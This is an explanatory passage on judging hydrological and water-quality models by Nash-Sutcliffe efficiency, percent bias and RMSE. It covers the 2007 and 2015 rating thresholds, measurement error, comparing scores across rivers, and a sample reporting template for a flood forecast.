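The survey also collected published scores, and in test periods the median NSE for river flow was 0.67 over 128 daily values and 0.63 over 70 monthly values, so the typical published model passes. There was much less evidence for nutrients, with only two monthly test values each for organic nitrogen, mineral nitrogen and organic phosphorus, yet the NSE limit for them is the same 0.50. None of this evidence connects a score with how well a decision turned out, so "satisfactory" means little more than that the model is about as good as those modellers had accepted before.

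### One test stated twice

RSR is the square root of 1 − NSE, so the RSR limits of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 correspond to NSE values of 0.75, 0.64 and 0.51. The RSR and NSE ratings can differ only when NSE falls between 0.50 and 0.51 or between 0.64 and 0.65, so passing both tests is almost no more evidence of a good model than passing one.

When a model's ratings conflict, Moriasi and colleagues prefer to report each one separately. Their example is a model that is very good on PBIAS, good on NSE and satisfactory on RSR, which they would call satisfactory overall. No model can have these ratings, because an NSE above 0.65 means an RSR below 0.60, but the advice is sound.

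PBIAS adds a second test. In a case study of the Leon River in Texas, the catchment model SWAT had an NSE of 0.69 for one part of the catchment in the test period, which is good, but it simulated 29 percent too much water, which is unsatisfactory. The study's results table labels the same NSE "very good" for another part of the catchment, so readers should look at the numbers as well as the labels.

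### Time steps and the 2015 revision

A simulation usually scores better on monthly values than on daily ones, because errors of opposite sign within a month cancel. Moriasi and colleagues cite a drainage model whose test-period NSE was 0.536 for daily values, which is satisfactory on the 2007 scale, and 0.870 for monthly values, which is very good. They therefore recommend stricter limits for longer time steps, but they give figures only for monthly values.

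Their own survey seems to contradict this, since the median daily NSE was higher than the monthly one. They suggest this may be because there were more daily values. A more likely explanation is that the daily and monthly values came largely from different models and rivers, whereas the drainage model lets us compare the same simulation at both time steps.

Moriasi and others revised the guidelines in 2015. For river flow, they kept the NSE limit of 0.50, applied it to daily, monthly and annual values, and tightened the PBIAS limit from 25 to 15 percent. They also required an R² (squared correlation) above 0.60. R² is never lower than NSE, so this requirement can rule out only models with an NSE between 0.50 and 0.60.

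For sediment and nutrients, the revision relaxed NSE and tightened bias:

| Quantity | NSE limit, 2007 | NSE limit, 2015 | PBIAS limit, 2007 | PBIAS limit, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 15% |
| Sediment | 0.50 | 0.45 | 55% | 20% |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | 0.50 | 0.35 | 70% | 30% |

Readers of a "satisfactory" rating have to check which version of the thresholds the modeller used, because a simulation with 20 percent too much water passes the 2007 test for percent bias but fails the 2015 one.

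### Errors in the measurements

A model can miss a limit because the observations are wrong. Daren Harmel, one of the researchers behind the 2007 guidelines, had estimated the size of these errors with other colleagues in 2006. They considered four sources: measuring the flow, collecting water samples, storing them and analysing them in a laboratory. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

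Total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + e₄²)

For example, errors of 10, 20, 5 and 10 percent give a total of 25 percent. The total depends mostly on the largest error, so halving the laboratory error from 10 to 5 percent would lower it only to 23.5 percent.

Under typical conditions and with reasonable care, the 2006 study estimated total measurement errors of 6 to 19 percent for river flow, 7 to 53 percent for sediment and 8 to 110 percent for nitrogen and phosphorus. The 2007 limits on PBIAS follow these ranges loosely. The sediment limit, 55 percent, is just above the top of its range, while the nutrient limit, 70 percent, is well below the top. The 2015 limit for nutrients is lower, at 30 percent, so an accurate nutrient model could fail because of errors in the measurements.

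Measurement errors also limit the NSE that a model can reach. Suppose a model reproduces the true flow exactly, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of p times the flow. If c is the coefficient of variation of the true flow, then over a long record:

NSE of a perfect model = c² / (c² + p²(1 + c²))

With p at 0.19, the top of the range for river flow, a perfect model would score 0.96 on a flashy river with a c of 2 and 0.70 on a steady river with a c of 0.3. Even a perfect model of the steady river would then not count as very good. With p at 0.06, a perfect model would score above 0.99 on the flashy river and 0.96 on the steady one.

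Persistent errors in the flow measurements shift PBIAS. If the curve that converts water level into flow gives values 10 percent too low throughout the record, a model that predicts the true flow exactly has a PBIAS of +11 percent.

Moriasi and colleagues suggest stricter limits when measurements are unusually good and looser ones when they are poor, though they add that very uncertain data may not be worth using. They cite US Environmental Protection Agency guidance on why a model may fail. The data may be inaccurate, the test period may differ from the calibration period, the modeller may have calibrated the model badly, or the model may need more detailed inputs or be unable to represent the catchment.

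### The same NSE on different rivers

An NSE limit of 0.50 allows an RMSE of up to 0.71 times the standard deviation of the observed flow. If the standard deviation is 10 m³/s, the largest acceptable RMSE is 7.1 m³/s. If it is 100, the largest acceptable RMSE is 71 m³/s. A user who needs errors of a certain size should work in the other direction:

Required NSE = 1 − (largest acceptable RMSE / standard deviation of the observations)²

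Suppose a canal operator can tolerate an RMSE of 20 m³/s. On the river with a standard deviation of 100 m³/s, this requires an NSE of 0.96, so a model rated "very good" at 0.80 would be far too inaccurate. On the river with a standard deviation of 10 m³/s, the required NSE is −3. Forecasting the mean flow every day would be accurate enough there, so the operator does not need a model.

The limit also does not account for how easy the river is to predict. On a strongly seasonal river, a model can pass at 0.50 and still be less accurate than predicting the average flow for each calendar day. Whether a model passes can depend on which years are in the record. The model in the earlier ten-year example fails narrowly at 0.48 but would pass easily without the one large flood.

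Harmel, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating, interpreting, and communicating performance of hydrologic/water quality models considering intended use*, describe a different scale by Ritter and Muñoz-Carpena, based on how far the standard deviation exceeds the RMSE. Its limits for the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90, at which the standard deviation is about 1.7, 2.2 and 3.2 times the RMSE.

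| NSE | Rating by the 2007 guidelines | Rating by Ritter and Muñoz-Carpena |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| 0.70 | Good | Acceptable |
| 0.78 | Very good | Acceptable |
| 0.85 | Very good | Good |
| 0.92 | Very good | Very good |

One argument for the stricter scale is that equal increases in NSE do not reduce the RMSE by equal percentages. Raising NSE from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers the RMSE by 11 percent, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers it by 29 percent. The 2007 scale gives every NSE above 0.75 the same label, although increases in this range reduce the RMSE by larger percentages. Harmel and colleagues call the alternative criterion objective. This is true of the conversion between NSE and the ratio, but the choice of 1.7 as the smallest acceptable ratio is still a judgement.

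### Limits for a purpose

Harmel and colleagues recommend deciding what the model is for before anything else, and setting the acceptable ranges before calibration. A modeller who sets them afterwards can always find a limit that the model passes. They distinguish three uses:

- Exploratory work, such as testing an early version of a model or sharing ideas with local residents, can tolerate low confidence in the results.
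- Planning, such as choosing where to put conservation measures, requires the model to get the differences between scenarios right. Very high accuracy in each prediction matters less.
- Regulatory and legal work, such as showing that a discharge broke a legal limit, requires both high accuracy and high precision.

Moriasi and colleagues similarly want the strictest limits for models that support lawsuits or new laws. Neither set of guidelines specifies how much stricter the limits should be, so a modeller has to work that out from the decision the model will support.

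Suppose a planning model simulates 20 percent too much flow both with and without a proposed wetland. It fails the 2015 limit on bias, but its estimate of the percentage change in flow could be exactly right. A model with no bias today could still get the change wrong. Scores for past flow do not directly test predictions of change, so the modeller would need records from a period when land use changed.

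Some decisions need a yes or no answer, such as Harmel and colleagues' examples of whether a river will leave its banks or whether pollution will exceed a legal level. For these, the modeller should count correct warnings, missed events and false alarms, and decide which mistake is worse. Both forecasts of the ten-day flood are very good by the 2007 ratings, but if a flood-warning service issues a warning at 35 m³/s, only forecast B would have triggered it. On the day the river reached 40 m³/s, B predicted 40 and A predicted 30.

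### Can NSE compare rivers?

Researchers who test one model on hundreds of rivers often map its NSE and conclude that it is more accurate in some regions than in others. Williams had such comparisons in mind when he proposed returning to RMSE and MAE in his 2025 paper *Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE for hydrologic model accuracy evaluation*. According to *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, he examined daily forecasts for river basins across the contiguous United States and found that NSE varied widely even between sites where the models had similar mean squared errors.

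Two made-up rivers show how this happens:

| River | Standard deviation of flow (m³/s) | RMSE (m³/s) | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Variable | 100 | 5 | 0.998 |

The errors are the same size on both rivers, but the NSE is much lower on the steady one, so treating NSE as a measure of accuracy would make the model look much worse there than it is.

In *Comment on Williams (2025)*, Martyn Clark and ten colleagues accept Williams's concerns as valid but argue that he paid little attention to earlier research on evaluating models. They add that RMSE mixes differences in accuracy with differences in flow variability when modellers compare sites, and that NSE and KGE support standard tests that let researchers compare their models consistently.

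The second objection is the most important. Suppose the variable river in the example were the steady river with every flow and forecast multiplied by ten. The model would be equally good on both by any reasonable standard, and its NSE would be 0.75 on both. But its RMSE would be 5 on the steady river and 50 on the variable one, so the RMSE column would now be the misleading one. Expressing flow as a depth of water over the catchment removes the effect of catchment area, but wet regions with large floods would still tend to have a higher RMSE than dry ones.

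Which score compares rivers more fairly therefore depends on how errors grow with variability. Across a set of rivers, the relation might be roughly:

RMSE = k × (standard deviation of flow)ᵇ

If b is 0, errors are the same size everywhere and RMSE depends only on the model's quality, k. If b is 1, errors grow in proportion to variability and NSE is the same on every river. If b is between 0 and 1, RMSE and NSE both rise with variability, so the two scores rank the rivers in opposite orders even though k is the same everywhere. A researcher can estimate b as the slope of the logarithm of RMSE plotted against the logarithm of the standard deviation.

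Williams is right that a map of NSE is not a map of error size, and this follows from the formula alone. His remedy works only if the reader wants to compare error sizes. The reply establishes that RMSE does not isolate a model's quality either, but it does not show or claim that NSE does. A study of many rivers should publish the RMSE, the standard deviation of the observations and the NSE for each river, so that readers can see whether a low NSE comes from large errors or from a river that barely varies. A skill score against a suitable reference would also indicate how hard each river is to predict.

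The argument about standard tests is a weaker defence of NSE in particular. Researchers can compare models consistently if they use the same rivers, days and score, and RMSE ranks models on any one river exactly as NSE does. NSE is more convenient for summarising many rivers because it has no units and a few large rivers cannot dominate the average, although small, steady rivers can.

### What an average NSE rewards

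When researchers average NSE over many series, they divide each series' squared errors by the spread of its observations:

Average NSE = 1 − average of (MSE of the series / variance of the series)

A squared error on a river with a standard deviation of 1 mm per day lowers the average Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency 100 times as much as the same squared error on a river with a standard deviation of 10 mm per day. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* that the best forecast is therefore a weighted mean of the possible flows instead of the ordinary mean. Each possible series is weighted by 1 divided by its sum of squared distances from its own mean, so series with little variation count for more.

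Suppose a forecaster must issue a three-day forecast when a dry spell and a wet spell are equally likely. The dry spell would bring flows of 4, 6 and 8 m³/s, and the wet spell 10, 22 and 16 m³/s. The sums of squared distances from each spell's mean flow are 8 and 72. The forecast with the highest expected Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is therefore an average of the two spells' flows with weights proportional to 1/8 and 1/72, or 90 percent for the dry spell and 10 percent for the wet one.

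| Forecast | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total | Average MSE | Average NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 7.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 33 | 29.7 | −5.2 |
| Weighted mean | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 21 | 48.7 | −1.2 |

The weighted mean has the better average NSE but predicts 36 percent too little water on average. A forecaster who knows the judges will average NSE scores best by forecasting flows close to those of the dry spell.

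Tyralis and Papacharalampous found an effect of similar size in real data. They predicted the daily flows of ten French rivers from 1999 to 2018 with a single series, calculated as either the ordinary mean or a weighted mean of the rivers. The ordinary mean averaged 1.28 mm per day. The weighted mean averaged 0.81 mm per day and was lower on 98 percent of days, because one river with little variation had 54 percent of the weight. The weighted mean had an average NSE of 0.36, compared with −0.09 for the ordinary mean, but its squared error was 43 percent larger.

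Using one series as the forecast for ten rivers is crude. A more realistic model predicts each day's flow from the previous two days' flows and the time of year, with the same five parameters for every river. It was fitted to data up to 2008, once to squared error and once to average NSE, and both versions were tested on the next ten years. With the latest gauge readings available, the choice of fitting criterion made little difference. The version fitted to NSE had an average NSE of 0.906, compared with 0.898 for the other, and its squared error was only 0.1 percent higher.

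The difference between the weighted and the ordinary mean disappears under some conditions:

- If the modeller judges forecasts on one observed series, there is only one weight, so it cannot change their ranking.
- If the possible series are symmetric around a constant value, the two means are equal. This is the case for independent normal values with the same mean and variance on every day.
- If the series are long and their variances settle at the same value, the weights become nearly equal. For the two means to converge, the weights must also become nearly unrelated to the flows.

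A long record alone is not enough, because a river with little variation keeps its large weight. The ten French series had 7,303 days each. Skewed data also slow convergence. In a simulation with 10,000 series of 100 values each, the weighted and ordinary means had the same average NSE for normal data with a constant mean. For lognormal data whose mean changed from step to step, the average NSE was 0.04 for the weighted mean and −0.23 for the ordinary one, although their squared errors differed by less than 1 percent.

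The result matters less for a model that makes a separate forecast for each river. If the modeller knows the river and the test period is long, the variance is nearly predictable, so the weight is almost the same whatever flows occur and has little effect on the best forecast. The result matters more when researchers score single years or floods separately and average the scores, because a wet year has both more water and more variation than a dry one. It also matters when one model has to serve many rivers and cannot fit them all well, because the weights then determine which rivers it fits best.

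Some modellers, including Kratzert and colleagues in 2019, add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so that rivers with nearly constant series don't dominate. This again changes the weights and therefore the best forecast. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* recommends choosing squared error if the user wants the mean, and telling forecasters in advance which score they will be judged by.

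### Comparing models from different studies

Machine-learning studies of river flow still report NSE in 2026, including the one that introduced the European global model AIFL. Readers naturally compare the values across papers, although the papers rarely use the same rivers and days. Walter Chen's condition in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios* shows when such a comparison gives contradictory answers. Written with averages instead of sums, it applies to any two records. Model B has both the larger RMSE and the larger NSE if:

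MSE of A < MSE of B < MSE of A × (variance of B's observations / variance of A's observations)

If model A has an MSE of 4 on observations with a variance of 10, its RMSE is 2 and its NSE is 0.60. If model B has an MSE of 9 on observations with a variance of 30, its RMSE is 3, which is worse, but its NSE is 0.70, which is better. With that variance, any MSE between 4 and 12 gives B a worse RMSE and a better NSE than A. Neither score shows which model is better, because that requires running both on the same days of observations.

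Published benchmarks make this easier. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2022) scored its National Hydrologic Model with the same standard measures it applied to the National Water Model. Besides the percent biases described earlier, these include NSE, KGE, the NSE of logarithms, two kinds of correlation and the ratio of standard deviations. A team with a new model can calculate the same measures at the same gauges over the same period.

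### A reporting template

The template below applies these points to forecast A of the ten-day flood. Suppose it predicts the flow one day ahead, and a flood-warning service will use it to warn residents when the river's flow is about to exceed 35 m³/s. Before the test, the service decided that the forecast must have a skill of at least 0.5 against persistence, predict the peak within 15 percent and miss no warnings.

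| Item | Entry for forecast A |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flood warnings at 35 m³/s |
| Limits, set before the test | Skill against persistence at least 0.5; peak within 15%; no missed warnings |
| Type of forecast | Daily flow, one day ahead, using the latest gauge reading |
| Test data | Ten days outside the calibration period, none missing |
| Observed flow | Mean 18.0 m³/s, standard deviation 9.8 m³/s |
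| Measurement error | About 10% at ordinary flows; unknown at the peak |
| Order of subtraction | Forecast minus observation |
| Size of errors | RMSE 3.3 m³/s, MAE 1.7 m³/s |
| NSE | 0.885 for daily values |
| Reference | On days 2 to 10, NSE is 0.09 for persistence and 0.88 for forecast A; skill 0.87 |
| Bias | PBIAS −3.9%; −13% on the three highest days, +6% on the other seven |
| Correlation and variability | r = 0.97, α = 0.74 |
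| Largest flood | Observed 40 m³/s, forecast 30 m³/s, error −25% |
| Largest contribution | Day 5 accounts for 90% of the squared error |
| Uncertainty of the scores | No interval, because the record contains only one flood |
| Result | Passes on skill, fails on the peak and misses the only warning |

The service should reject forecast A, despite its high NSE. A reservoir operator who needs the total volume within 10 percent could accept it for this event, since its total was only 3.9 percent too low. Forecast B would pass all three flood-warning tests, but one flood is too little evidence to trust it with warnings.

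Readers can use the entries for the observed flow to convert between NSE and RMSE, and the row for measurement error to see how much of an apparent bias could come from the gauge. Skill against persistence covers days 2 to 10 because a persistence forecast for day 1 would need an earlier reading.

For a record of ten years or more, the modeller should also report a 90 percent interval for the score, calculated by resampling whole years. The intervals in Clark and colleagues (2021) were often wider than 0.1, so a modeller should not call an NSE of 0.52 a clear pass at 0.50. For a simulation, the modeller should replace persistence with a reference that uses no recent gauge readings, and name the source of the rainfall data.

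A study of many rivers can put the same entries for each river in a data file and print a summary. The summary should include the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of NSE and skill, and the number of rivers where the model did worse than the reference. Rivers below the 10th percentile deserve individual checks, because a gauge fault, a nearly constant flow and a model failure can all produce a low NSE.
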